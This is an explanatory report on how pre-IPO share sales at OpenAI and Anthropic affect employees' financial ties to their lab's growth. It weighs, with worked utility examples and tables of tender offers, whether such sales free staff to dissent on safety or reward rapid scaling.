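# Whether selling shares before an IPO loosens AI employees' financial ties to their lab's growth

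## How AI staff are paid in shares and sell them before a listing

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, pay their staff partly in salary and largely in equity, meaning shares, options or similar claims on the company's value. The two most relevant labs here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, described OpenAI's stock pay, spread over about 4,000 employees, as the highest of any technology start-up in history.

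Until November 2026 both labs were private companies, so employees could own valuable shares but couldn't sell them on a stock exchange. Staff at private companies traditionally wait to sell until an initial public offering (IPO), or listing, when the company puts its shares on an exchange. Since 2021 the labs have also let staff sell some shares earlier, in occasional sales that the company organises. HR Reporter's *AI liquidity* cites a June 2026 estimate by the news site The Information that early employees and investors at the two labs had raised about $14 billion this way in five years. OpenAI staff sold roughly $7 billion more that summer.

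These sales are relevant to a lab's safety culture, meaning how readily staff raise safety concerns and how the company treats those concerns and the people who raise them. An employee whose whole wealth depends on the lab's share price has a reason to favour growth and to keep quiet about anything that might slow it. Whether selling some of the shares weakens that reason is an open question.

### One employee, from grant to sale

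Suppose an engineer joined OpenAI in the autumn of 2022. The terms of the share sale are OpenAI's own, but her grant is invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

She receives 120,000 restricted stock units. Each is a promise of one share once she meets certain conditions, mainly staying for a set time. A quarter of the units vest, or become her own, at the end of each year for four years. If she leaves early, she keeps what has vested and normally forfeits the rest.

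Many schedules begin with a "cliff", a minimum stay before anything vests. A one-year wait has long been standard in Silicon Valley, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why OpenAI Is Abandoning Vesting Cliffs in the Race for AI Talent* explains. OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would drop the wait altogether, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, reported that the company wanted new staff to be able to take risks without fearing dismissal before their first equity arrives. "Risks" here probably means ambitious projects, not open dissent. Still, by giving this reason, OpenAI concedes that people are more careful when equity is just out of reach.

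By December 2024, half of the engineer's units, 60,000, have vested. OpenAI then runs a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff may sell shares at a set price to investors or to the company. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*, reported that the Japanese investment group SoftBank would buy up to $1.6 billion of stock at $210 a share. Only people whose units dated back more than two years could take part. About 400 current and former employees qualified, at a company that then had more than 2,000 employees. They had until 24 December to decide whether to sell and how much. Each faced a sale cap, or individual limit, of $10 million.

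At $210 the engineer's vested shares are worth $12.6 million. She sells about 47,600 of them, the most the cap allows, for $10 million before tax. She still has about 12,400 vested shares and 60,000 unvested units, together worth $15.2 million.

The sale cut her exposure, meaning how much her wealth changes when the lab's share price changes, by about 40%. Counting her unvested units, a one-dollar move in the price used to change her wealth by $120,000 and now changes it by about $72,400. If the price later doubles, what she kept will be worth more than everything she held before the sale. Her liquid savings, which she can live on without the lab's consent and regardless of its share price, have grown from whatever she had put aside from her salary to several million dollars. Much of the disagreement about share sales is over whether exposure or savings matters more. Those who think exposure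 drives behaviour will call this a moderate change, while those who think people speak up once they no longer need the next pay cheque will call it a very large one.

If she had instead resigned in November 2024, she would have forfeited 60,000 unvested units, worth $12.6 million at the sale price. She could still have joined the sale, since former staff qualified too. Goldman noted that even Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic and now runs it, seemed to meet the criteria. But current employees had priority if people wanted to sell more than SoftBank would buy, and OpenAI assured former employees of only $2 million each. This priority may have made little difference, because OpenAI put all the eligible stock at $2 billion, so at most $400 million of it could have gone without a buyer. Most of her loss from resigning would have been the unvested units, which she could not have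 sold in the tender offer even if she had stayed.

### The main sales and their terms

Labs run these sales partly because staff press for them. Employees may owe tax on their equity before they can sell any of it, and those whose shares vested long ago grow impatient to turn them into cash. Javier Avalos, head of the market-data firm Caplight, described that pressure at OpenAI in the Information article that HR Reporter summarised.

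Staff may sell their shares to outside investors or to the lab itself, which buys them back with its own money. Anthropic's first sale, in May 2025, was a buyback (The Decoder, *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*). For its second, in early 2026, it brought in outside investors (The Business Times, *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*).

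Outside investors bought the shares in OpenAI's October 2025 employee sale. Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, named SoftBank, Thrive Capital and Dragoneer Investment Group among the buyers lined up that August. Investors wanted more stock than the sale cap allowed, and at their request OpenAI tripled it from $10 million to $30 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. In August 2026, OpenAI bought employees' shares itself, Mint reported.

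A lab often prices a tender offer at the share price from its latest funding round. Press reports may give either of two valuations for that same price. The "pre-money" valuation excludes the cash investors have just put in, and the "post-money" valuation includes it. Anthropic raised $30 billion in its February 2026 round, so the $350 billion and $380 billion valuations in coverage of its staff sale correspond to the same share price. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) confirms that the lower figure is pre-money. OpenAI's valuations of $730 billion and $852 billion likewise differ by the $122 billion it raised in March 2026.

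Anthropic's share prices in the table come from Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, which examined the company's prospectus, the document a company must publish before a listing. The prices are adjusted for a September 2026 split that turned each share into ten.

| Sale | Valuation and share price | Total | Buyer | Who could sell | Sale cap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
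| OpenAI, November–December 2024 | $157 billion; $210 | About $1.5 billion (SoftBank offered up to $1.6 billion) | SoftBank | Current and former staff with units more than two years old; about 400 people | $10 million; former staff sure of only $2 million | Goldman; Mint |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | $61.5 billion; $5.61 | Several hundred million dollars | Anthropic (buyback) | Current and former staff with at least two years' service | 20% of holdings, at most $2 million | The Decoder; Protos |
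| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | Outside investors | Current and former staff who had held shares for two years; more than 600 took part | $30 million; about 75 people reached it | The Decoder; Mint |
| Anthropic, February–April 2026 | $350 billion pre-money; $25.91 | $5–6 billion on offer | Outside investors | Current and former staff with at least 12 months' service | The Business Times gives none | The Business Times; Protos |
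| OpenAI, August 2026 | $852 billion | About $7 billion | OpenAI (buyback) | Current and former staff | Mint gives none | Mint |

The table lists only the largest sales. The Information counted at least eight at OpenAI by June 2026, worth more than $9 billion in total. The two in the table, from 2024 and 2025, account for about $8.1 billion of that, so the earlier ones were small. Large-scale selling is barely two years old at OpenAI and even newer at Anthropic, which leaves a short period in which to look for effects on how staff behave.

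The money from the October 2025 sale was also unevenly divided. Seventy-five people received $30 million each, or about $2.25 billion in total. That was a third of the money, though they made up at most an eighth of the sellers. The rest averaged roughly $8 million. Because of the two-year holding rule, many of them were selling for the first time since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

Selling at the last round's price can be expensive when the next round is close. Anthropic's staff sold shares in April 2026 at $25.91 each, the price investors had paid in February. In May, new investors paid $58.90, so the April sellers had received less than half of what their shares were worth a month later. According to Protos, those sellers included Dario Amodei and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Staff who expect such jumps have a good financial reason to keep their shares, even if they want to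 spread their risk.

### Where the labs stand in December 2026

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US securities regulator on 26 October, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Investors in the offering paid $83 a share, and Anthropic raised $107 billion including a private placement, Gulf News reported. After a shaky start, the price stood near $121 on 3 December, which valued the company at about $1.6 trillion, according to dpa-AFX's *'WSJ': OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht*. That is more than twenty times the price in the May 2025 buyback. Staff may now sell on the open market, but only in stages, because most of their shares are still under a lock-up (a period after a listing in which insiders may not sell some or all of their shares).

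OpenAI is still private. It filed draft listing papers in June 2026 and had planned to list that year, but has since postponed the listing to the first half of 2027, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December. In September it wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion; by December it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had not closed the round, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). Revenue was also behind internal targets, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* described investors as increasingly worried about the company's finances.

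OpenAI staff still turn their shares into cash mainly through share sales the company organizes, and the date of a listing is uncertain. Anthropic staff have a daily market price for their shares and a published timetable for selling them.

### Four parts of the financial tie

"Financial tie" covers several things that a share sale affects differently. The engineer's case already contained all of them.

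- Vested shares are the employee's own, and their value moves with the lab's share price. A tender offer acts directly on this part, up to the sale cap. She keeps these shares if she resigns, so they give her a stake in the lab's growth but only a weak reason to stay.

- Unvested shares also move with the price, and she loses them if she leaves or if the lab dismisses her. An ordinary tender offer does not reduce them. They are large at Anthropic, where most restricted stock units need four years of service and also needed the listing to go ahead. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* drew the size from the prospectus: had the listing taken place on 30 June 2026, the company would have booked $2.9 billion for these units at once, with another $23.7 billion to follow over the coming years. Accountants value such units at the date of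 the grant, so after a steep rise in the share price the sum at stake for staff is larger than the expense.

- Dependence on the lab's permission to sell exists because a private company's staff have no exchange to go to. The lab decides whether a sale happens, when, at what price, for whom and up to what limit. Cash from one sale makes an employee less needy at the next, but the shares she still holds remain subject to the same permission. A listing removes most of this dependence once the lock-up has run out.

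- The hope of future grants is the least visible part, since nobody owns a grant that the lab has not yet made. It can still be worth a great deal. Anthropic's board approved about 91 million new units after 30 June 2026, with a value of $5.8 billion at the time of the grant, as Protos noted. An employee who wants a share of the next round has to remain in the job and in favour with whoever hands out the units. Selling old shares does nothing to this hope, except that a richer person may care less about it.

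A sale before a listing therefore mainly reduces an employee's vested shares and increases their liquid savings. It leaves their unvested shares and future grants roughly unchanged.

There are three competing views of how these sales affect staff. The first is that the sales spread staff's wealth beyond the lab, which frees them to dissent, resign or support regulation that might lower the lab's value. The second is that the sales reward rapid scaling, because staff can turn each jump in valuation into cash, and that they keep staff in place and agreeable while they wait for the next sale. The third is that the sales change little, either because staff can sell much less than they keep or because money never decided whether they spoke up.

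## The case that selling shares frees staff to dissent

An AI lab employee with $10 million may still be unable to risk speaking out if nearly all of that money is in her employer's shares. If she thinks she could lose those shares by dissenting, she would be risking almost everything she owns. Economists call her undiversified, meaning that most of her wealth is in one asset. The argument that share sales free staff to dissent starts from this position.

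An employee with little money outside the lab benefits greatly from additional savings, which could cover rent, a lawyer or a year without work. A tender offer lets her get that money by selling some of her shares. Once she has enough to live on, losing the rest of her stake would hurt much less, so it takes less courage to object to a product launch, testify to a legislature or resign. If this argument is right, the first million or two matters most, and a lab can make its staff freer to disagree with it by letting them sell a modest portion of their shares.

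### What shares are worth to someone who owns little else

The theory comes from research on executive pay. In *Stock Options for Undiversified Executives* (working paper 2000, journal publication 2002), Hall and Murphy asked how much stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, are worth to the executives who receive them. Outside investors can sell their options or hedge them by taking a position that gains when the shares fall, but executives can do neither. Hall and Murphy therefore calculated how much guaranteed cash would leave an executive as well off as the option does.

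How much an executive values a stock option depends on how much of his wealth is already in the company and on his relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to him as he gets richer. In the paper's main example, the option costs the company $16.55. An executive with a risk aversion of 2 and half his wealth in company stock values it at 63.5% of that cost, while one with a risk aversion of 3 and two-thirds of his wealth in the stock values it at 21.1%.

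Ordinary shares are discounted less than options because they are much less likely to end up worthless. The executive with a risk aversion of 2 and half of his $5 million in company stock would want $375,000 of restricted stock to replace $300,000 in cash, so a dollar of stock is worth about 80 cents to him. In *The Trouble with Stock Options*, Hall and Murphy extended the point from executives to ordinary workers, and thought options an especially inefficient way to pay lower-level staff.

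An AI lab employee can easily be less diversified than anyone in these examples. According to the theory, she has good reason to sell some shares, even at a poor price. The Anthropic staff who sold in April 2026 missed a large gain on those shares when the price more than doubled just afterwards, but selling had also insured them against a fall.

Hall and Murphy wrote about pay and didn't infer that an employee who values cash highly will dissent once she has it. Their model also gives a reason to doubt that inference. When the share price and the option's fixed price are both $30, a $1 rise in the shares adds 86 cents to the option's market value. It adds only 63 cents to the option's value to an executive with half his wealth in the stock, and 27 cents for a more risk-averse executive with two-thirds. Less diversified people gain less from each further rise. An employee who has just sold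 some shares may therefore care more about the price of each one she has left, and selling a fifth of her stake may reduce her interest in the lab's growth by less than a fifth.

### A worked example

Suppose an employee has $200,000 in savings and $10 million in shares, and expects to lose all the shares if she speaks out. Suppose also that her well-being follows the natural logarithm of her wealth, which economists call logarithmic utility. Every doubling of wealth is then worth the same to her, whether from $200,000 to $400,000 or from $5 million to $10 million. Her relative risk aversion is 1, so she minds risk less than Hall and Murphy's executives do.

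Speaking out would take her from $10.2 million to $0.2 million. The cost is:

ln(10.2 / 0.2) = 3.93

Now the lab holds a tender offer. She sells $2 million of shares, pays 40% in tax and keeps $1.2 million. She has $1.4 million in savings and $8 million in shares, or $9.4 million altogether. If she speaks out and loses the remaining shares, the cost is:

ln(9.4 / 1.4) = 1.90

The cost of dissent has halved, although her exposure has fallen by only a fifth.

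Before the sale, a 10% risk of losing her shares is as bad for her as losing $3.3 million for certain. After the sale, the same risk is as bad as losing $1.6 million. Almost all of the improvement comes from her savings, which have risen sevenfold. If she spends $150,000 a year, they would have lasted 16 months before the sale and would last more than nine years after it.

A more risk-averse employee gains more from the sale. With a risk aversion of 2, the lower of the two values in Hall and Murphy's examples, the cost of dissent falls by 88%.

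Whistleblower law also tries to reduce the expected harm that deters employees from speaking out, which is roughly the chance of retaliation multiplied by how badly it would hurt. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) recommends banning retaliation, on the grounds that protected staff could be significantly more likely to report wrongdoing. A ban makes an employee less likely to lose her shares, and savings from an earlier sale reduce the harm if she loses them anyway. Anyone who expects legal protection to produce more reports should therefore expect savings to have some effect too. The size of that effect is an empirical question, and it could be small if most staff who stay silent do so because they agree with their employer.

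The halving also depends on assumptions about what she already has and what she could lose. The table repeats the calculation with one assumption changed at a time. In every row she sells $2 million of shares and keeps $1.2 million.

| Assumption | Cost of dissent before the sale | Cost after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above: $0.2 million in savings, and all shares at risk | 3.93 | 1.90 | −52% |
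| She already has $2 million in savings | 1.79 | 1.25 | −30% |
| She can also count on $3 million of future earnings elsewhere | 1.42 | 1.04 | −27% |
| Half of her shares are unvested, and she can lose only those | 0.67 | 0.76 | +13% |
| She keeps all her shares, but their price halves | 0.67 | 0.55 | −18% |

In the basic example, $200,000 is all the employee would ever have after leaving, which is unrealistic for an experienced AI researcher whom several companies would like to hire. If she can count on earning $3 million elsewhere, dissent was less frightening to begin with, and the sale changes less. The argument is therefore strongest for people who lack good alternatives: staff in less sought-after jobs, staff whose visa depends on their employer, or anyone who expects that publicly criticizing one lab would deter other labs from hiring them.

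### If she keeps her vested shares

The most doubtful assumption is that an employee who speaks out would lose the shares she could have sold. Normally she would forfeit only her unvested shares, which she can't sell in a tender offer.

The fourth row of the table shows what follows. She has $5 million in vested shares and $5 million in unvested shares, and she sells $2 million of the vested ones. The cost of dissent doesn't fall. It even seems to rise slightly, but only because the table counts her unsold shares before tax and her cash after it. If every share counts at its after-tax value, the cost is 0.66 both before and after the sale. She has merely exchanged one thing she would have kept for another. (The same correction makes the basic example a little more favourable to the argument, with a fall of 57%.)

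So the argument holds only if her vested shares are at risk or of little use to her. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of vested equity if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government licensing of advanced AI, said that fear of having to give up equity kept staff from telling the US government about dangerous activities. It called for a guarantee that labs would not retaliate against critics by interfering with any vested benefit. If a lab gives such a guarantee and staff believe it, an early sale loses much of its benefit, because the shares are already safe.

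But even safe shares in a private company don't cover living expenses. An employee who resigns with $5 million in vested shares and $200,000 in the bank has to find an income or wait for a buyer. If she also fears that the lab will exclude her from future tender offers, she may treat the shares as nearly worthless for the next few years, which puts her close to the position in the basic example.

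The last row covers the share price. An employee who publicly backs strict regulation may keep her job and all her shares but still expect them to lose value if the regulation passes. A sale helps her only about as much as it reduces her exposure, so the halving does not occur here. The argument is therefore strongest for someone who fears losing vested shares or the chance to sell them, and considerably weaker for someone whose main worry is the share price. For someone who worries only about forfeiting unvested shares, the sale provides little beyond money to live on.

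### Who holds this view

The argument that tender offers make lab staff freer to dissent is mostly implied in public writing. Lab employees and critics tend to state one or two of its steps while discussing their own finances or a conflict of interest.

A researcher who writes as TurnTrout came close to making this argument in 2023, when he was about to join Google DeepMind. In *How should TurnTrout handle his DeepMind equity situation?*, an online dialogue with another forum user, habryka, he said he wanted his wealth to depend less on Google's share price so that he could make "clearheaded decisions about deployment and research directions". He had considered declining the equity until he realised how much of his pay it made up. The two discussed offsetting his exposure by borrowing and selling Google shares, buying protection against a fall in the price, or promising any gains to charity.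 habryka also considered setting up a fund to buy researchers' equity. His employment contract, when it arrived, cited a company policy that forbade all staff to hedge Google stock, which TurnTrout thought probably ruled out most of these plans.

In the comments on the dialogue, one reader advised selling each batch of shares as soon as it vests. Google is a listed company, so its staff can do this except when the company bars them from trading. Staff at a private lab have to wait for a tender offer, so these offers matter more to them than their size alone would suggest.

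TurnTrout didn't think the problem was severe for him. He doubted that his decisions would move Google's share price much, and he didn't greatly fear that equity would change his views. An executive working on safety at Google wrote in the comments that the share price almost never entered into normal work, except in public communication, where a bad talk could damage the stock but no talk could be good enough to help it. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that money may influence what staff say in public more than what they do in their daily work. Public speech is also where savings should help, according to this argument.

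Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, wrote that he would try to arrange his lifestyle and financial commitments so that he stayed comfortable both with leaving the company and with its equity losing value. He still saw some risk that the equity would distort his judgement. When a reader asked why he was taking it at all, he said he would accept it for now and might give it up later. His reasons included the good that donations could do and the security and freedom to choose later work that money would give him. Selling some of the shares is one way to get some of that security and freedom with less risk of bias, but Carlsmith's own plan relied on how he lived, and he didn't mention tender offers as part of it.

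Adam Scholl raised the idea with Holden Karnofsky, who had far more at stake. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) announced that he was leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to work on AI risk at the Carnegie think tank. His wife is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether he was doing anything about it, such as trying to turn equity into cash. Later that year, Scholl's *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity* proposed that policy for AI labs.

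Karnofsky replied two weeks later that his wife had no current plan to sell her whole stake. He wrote that the decision was hers, and that the equity carried voting rights, so giving it up could affect how the company was governed. He also doubted that a sale would much reduce his conflict of interest, since nobody could call him impartial while married to the president of an AI company. He added that he had publicly said the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would, if anything, lower the equity's value.

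His reply about impartiality works well for a founder's household, where money is one tie among several, but less well for an engineer whose main tie to the lab is her shares and her job. Scholl had asked about bias, while the argument for tender offers is mainly about fear. A sale could make it easier for an employee to act against her sympathies even if it didn't change them.

Some people recommend selling for reasons that have nothing to do with dissent. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months and urged his former colleagues to sell in tender offers if they could. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that he thought the share price was unlikely to double after a listing but could plausibly fall by half, which is an ordinary argument for diversifying. He was anxious about his own shares, worth about $700,000, which he couldn't sell and which he called a "huge proportion"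 of his net worth. His example weakens the claim that staff must sell before they can speak, because he said publicly that AI labs were overvalued while much of his wealth depended on the price of one. However, he had already left, and doubting a valuation is less provocative than accusing a company of endangering people.

Giving up the whole stake is a more drastic way to gain the same independence. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety two months before his shares there would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. A tender offer would let someone in a similar position reduce her stake without leaving, if she had worked there long enough to take part.

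### Whether new money brings new commitments

Cash from a share sale makes an employee freer to dissent only if she keeps it available. After a first sale she may buy a house, move her children to a private school or agree that her partner should stop working. She then needs a high income to keep up these expenses, and may depend on the lab more than she did when she rented a flat and had $200,000 in the bank.

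In the worked example, if she commits $1 million of her new savings to things she can't undo, only the rest is available. Her cost of dissent after the sale is then ln(8.4/0.4) = 3.04, well above the 1.90 without those commitments but still below the 3.93 she faced before the sale. She would have to commit $1.24 million, slightly more than the $1.2 million she kept after tax, to raise the cost back to its pre-sale level.

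So ordinary spending weakens the effect without reversing it. A house bought outright is hardly a commitment, since she can sell it if she needs the money. Debt is more dangerous, because if she uses the $1.2 million as a deposit on a much more expensive house and plans to pay the mortgage from later tender offers, her commitments can easily exceed her savings. Using the money to exercise options in the same lab would have a similar effect, because it puts the cash back into the lab's shares.

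Carlsmith's plan to keep his commitments low is the obvious remedy, and it requires only restraint. But employees will protect their independence only if they want it, and those who do may be the ones who would have spoken up anyway.

Some people also keep feeling insecure long after their finances stop justifying it. One interviewee in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) said that engineers with large equity packages ask "What if that changes" surprisingly often. The logarithm applies only if a person with $1.4 million in the bank feels the difference. She may not if she compares herself with colleagues who have $30 million, or expects her skills to be obsolete in three years. A sale would still help her if she were fired, but it would do little to make her risk being fired.

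## The case that selling shares ties staff to rapid growth

Selling shares could tie staff to rapid growth in three ways. It pays them whenever the lab's valuation jumps, and it lets them take a profit before any long-run harm shows in the share price. It also leaves them with money in the bank, so they have less to fear from losing their remaining shares, whatever the cause. That may make them more willing to criticise the lab, but also more willing to see it take risks that could ruin it. The research behind these mechanisms mostly concerns start-up founders and executives of listed companies, so the case depends heavily on how far that research applies to a lab's engineers.

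### A payday after each rise in valuation

Labs tie their share sales to funding rounds. Anthropic planned its early-2026 sale alongside a funding round, at the valuation under discussion for that round, and the sale's terms could still change with the round, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic plans employee tender offer at US$350 billion valuation*. OpenAI began preparing its August 2026 buyback after its March round closed and kept that round's valuation, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI据称完成70亿美元员工股票回购 IPO前释放股权流动性* (凤凰网, 2026). Investors pay more for a lab they expect to grow faster, so selling at the price investors pay rewards staff for growth.

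Repeated sales also bring the reward sooner. OpenAI's three largest sales came about ten months apart. Without any tender offers, an engineer who joined in 2022 would still be waiting for a listing. A reward that may arrive within the year is much harder to ignore in daily work than one four or five years away.

This mechanism works only if a higher price brings staff more cash. The sale cap partly prevents that. The engineer who sold $10 million of shares at $210 would also have received $10 million at $420, by selling half as many. The higher price would have rewarded her only through the shares she kept, just as it rewards someone who can't sell at all. But in OpenAI's October 2025 sale, only about 75 of more than 600 sellers reached the cap, so the others could get more cash from a higher price.

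Staff also have to believe that their own conduct affects the share price. Suppose an employee's objection delays a product and lowers the price at the next sale by 1%. If she was going to sell $1 million of shares, she loses $10,000, which is unlikely to silence anyone who thinks the product is dangerous. But in a sale the size of OpenAI's latest, all the sellers together lose $70 million. Her colleagues may resent the objection much more than she regrets making it. If regular sales do discourage dissent, I expect peer pressure to matter more than each person's own loss.

 

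### What investors offer founders for taking risks

An investor who owns small stakes in many companies can do well even if most of them fail. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) bases a theory of start-ups on this fact. Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, depend on a few enormous successes. In data from one large backer of such funds, about 6% of investments produced about 60% of the returns. A fund therefore wants every company it backs to try for explosive growth. A founder has most of his wealth in one company, so he would often prefer a safer course.

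Broughman and Wansley think the two sides settle this with an unwritten bargain. The founder pursues the risky strategy, and the investors let him sell some shares early, keep his job when the company struggles and land softly if it fails. Neither side can put these promises in a contract, so investors build a reputation for keeping them. Customers, the public and others outside the bargain bear some of the risk and get nothing in return. Broughman and Wansley also describe a strategy from LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, who advises fast-growing start-ups to "let fires burn", meaning to neglect long-term risks until they threaten the company's survival. A lab that followed this advice would put off a lot of safety work.

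Their numerical example has a start-up that needs $20 million, half now and half later. After the first payment, the founder chooses a cautious or a risky strategy. Luck is then good or bad in each of two stages, with even odds each time, so each row below has a 25% chance. The investors hold preferred shares, which let them take back their $20 million before anyone else is paid and then share in the rest. All figures are in millions of dollars.

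| Luck in stage one, then stage two | Company's value, cautious strategy | Company's value, risky strategy | Founder's payout, risky strategy | Same, with a $2 million early sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, bad | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad, good | 25 | 50 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| Good, bad | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Good, good | 75 | 150 | 102.9 | 100.9 |
| Average | 33 | 50 | 30 | 30 |

The founder sells some shares early, after good luck in stage one but before anyone knows how stage two will go. The sale leaves his average payout at $30 million but makes the actual payout less uncertain. Broughman and Wansley assume that his well-being follows the square root of his money, so he needs four times as much to be twice as well off. On that assumption, the gamble is worth as much to him as a certain $12.75 million without the early sale, and about $15.2 million with it. The investors have made him almost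 $2.5 million better off at no expected cost to themselves.

In this example the founder chooses his strategy before he sells anything, so only the prospect of cash can influence the choice. Even without that prospect, he would favour the risky strategy, because the preferred shares leave him with little or nothing unless the company is a huge success. The early sale makes the deal more attractive to him, and investors can add to the pressure by hinting that only founders who take risks will get to sell.

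Cash in hand matters more when a larger company offers to buy the start-up, another case that Broughman and Wansley discuss. A nervous founder might accept a low price to be safe. If investors buy some of his shares instead, he has enough money to feel safe refusing the offer and can keep gambling with the rest.

Such sales had become common by 2021, when a partner at a Silicon Valley law firm said that half of early funding deals included a share sale by the founders. Some took place around the time of serious misconduct. Parker Conrad, who founded the insurance start-up Zenefits, sold $10 million of shares in 2015, months before it emerged that he had written software to help employees skip legally required training. Adam Neumann took at least $700 million out of the office-rental company WeWork, through share sales and loans, before its failed listing. These cases show that founders can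 get rich before trouble surfaces, but not that the prospect of selling caused the trouble. The two authors also see a possible benefit in such sales, since a founder with some cash may demand fewer privileges and accept closer supervision.

### Whether the model fits ordinary staff

Most lab employees hold equity without the special rights of preferred shares and have no say in strategy. The example can still be used to test whether cash would make such a person favour more risk. Ignoring taxes, later funding rounds and the investors' first claim, an employee with no savings who owns 10% of the company in plain shares would have a stake worth an average of $3.3 million under the cautious strategy and $5 million under the risky one. Under the square-root formula, she still prefers the cautious strategy, because she values it as much as a guaranteed $2.9 million and the risky one as much as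 a guaranteed $2.3 million.

If she sells a tenth of her shares for $330,000 before the company chooses a strategy, the cautious strategy is then worth $3.0 million to her and the risky one $3.1 million. She preferred the cautious strategy before this small sale, but now she favours the risky one.

The result depends on how much she fears risk and on her other savings. With the logarithmic formula used earlier for the cost of dissent, she would have to sell more than 40% of her shares before she preferred the gamble. Anthropic's May 2025 buyback allowed staff to sell at most 20%. With the square-root formula, a little over $200,000 in the bank would make her prefer the gamble before she sold any shares. So a first sale can change the attitude of someone with few savings, while a multimillionaire's fifth sale probably changes little. People with few savings also stand to gain the most freedom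 to dissent.

However, an engineer who favours more risk can't order the lab to take it. She also doesn't have the founder's bargain with investors, since the labs have let people sell once they have worked there long enough, whatever strategy they support. The model fits executives much better, and Anthropic's two most senior ones, Dario and Daniela Amodei, sold shares in April 2026.

Staff do have some influence. They decide how hard to look for faults in a model and whether to report a borderline test result, and together they can put pressure on a board, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. A weaker version of the bargain may also apply to them as a group, because investors may not buy shares again if the lab stops growing. But each person can benefit from a sale without helping to bring it about, so their incentive is much weaker than a founder's.

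Savings also protect her from only some risks. They will support her if the lab goes bankrupt or loses a lawsuit, but they are little use in a disaster that harms everyone, including her and her family. The model therefore better explains why she would take commercial risks than why she would be indifferent to catastrophe.

### Selling before the harm shows

A decision that raises the share price this year may cause damage that nobody notices for five years. Anyone who sells in between keeps the gain and avoids the loss. After the financial crisis, Bebchuk and Fried made this argument about executives of listed companies in *Paying for Long-Term Performance* (2009; law review version 2010). They objected that executives could usually sell their shares as soon as they vested. An executive who plans to sell soon has a reason to raise the price before the sale, for example through deals that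 improve current profits but create large hidden risks.

Their remedy was to separate vesting from selling. An executive would still come to own shares after each year of work, but she would have to hold them for a further fixed period, such as ten years, without hedging them. She could sell enough at vesting to pay the tax. In a summary of the work, Bebchuk and Fried also proposed limiting the fraction of her unrestricted equity that an executive could sell in any one year.

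They rejected the simpler rule of making executives hold their shares until they retire. That rule gives executives with the most valuable shares the strongest reason to leave, and those about to retire can still profit from a short-lived rise in the share price. At a lab, the same rule could drive out experienced safety researchers just as their shares became valuable.

Bebchuk and Fried cited a 2002 *Fortune* study as evidence that insiders can profit before a collapse. It covered 25 companies where 466 executives had sold $23 billion of shares before the price crashed. *Fortune* considered only companies whose shares had fallen by at least 75% and ranked them by how much executives had sold, so the study can't be used to estimate how often heavy selling precedes a crash. Other researchers have run a more direct test by looking for changes in executives' conduct close to the dates when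 they can sell.

If Anthropic had applied a ten-year rule to everyone, none of its employees could have sold any shares except to pay tax, because the company was founded in 2021. The labs' actual limits are much looser. Anthropic's 20% cap in 2025 resembled the yearly limit that Bebchuk and Fried proposed, but under OpenAI's $10 million cap, the engineer in the opening example could sell about 47,600 of her 60,000 vested shares at once.

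A holding period gives employees a reason to prevent harm only if the harm would eventually lower the share price. Bebchuk and Fried wanted to protect shareholders, but a product can injure the public for years while making its owners richer. Employees must also have some control over the outcome. Bebchuk and Fried noted that only about 30% of a company's share-price movement comes from factors specific to that company, and that the chief executive accounts for only part of this. An ordinary engineer accounts for almost none. Making her wait ten years to sell would give her very little extra reason to prevent a particular accident, and would deprive her of savings that might help her speak out about it. The argument for a holding period is much stronger for the few people who decide what the lab releases and when.

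An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that managers who must hold their shares for long periods may limit their own risk in ways that harm the firm and the economy. For someone who thinks AI labs take too many risks, that caution is an argument for holding periods.

### Selling compared with holding

An employee who can't sell her shares still wants their price to rise, and she has more money at stake than a colleague who has sold some. The engineer in the opening example cut her exposure by about 40% when she sold. An employee who sells should therefore be compared with one who can't, rather than with one who owns no shares. Most of the financial tie to growth comes from owning shares at all, and selling reduces it.

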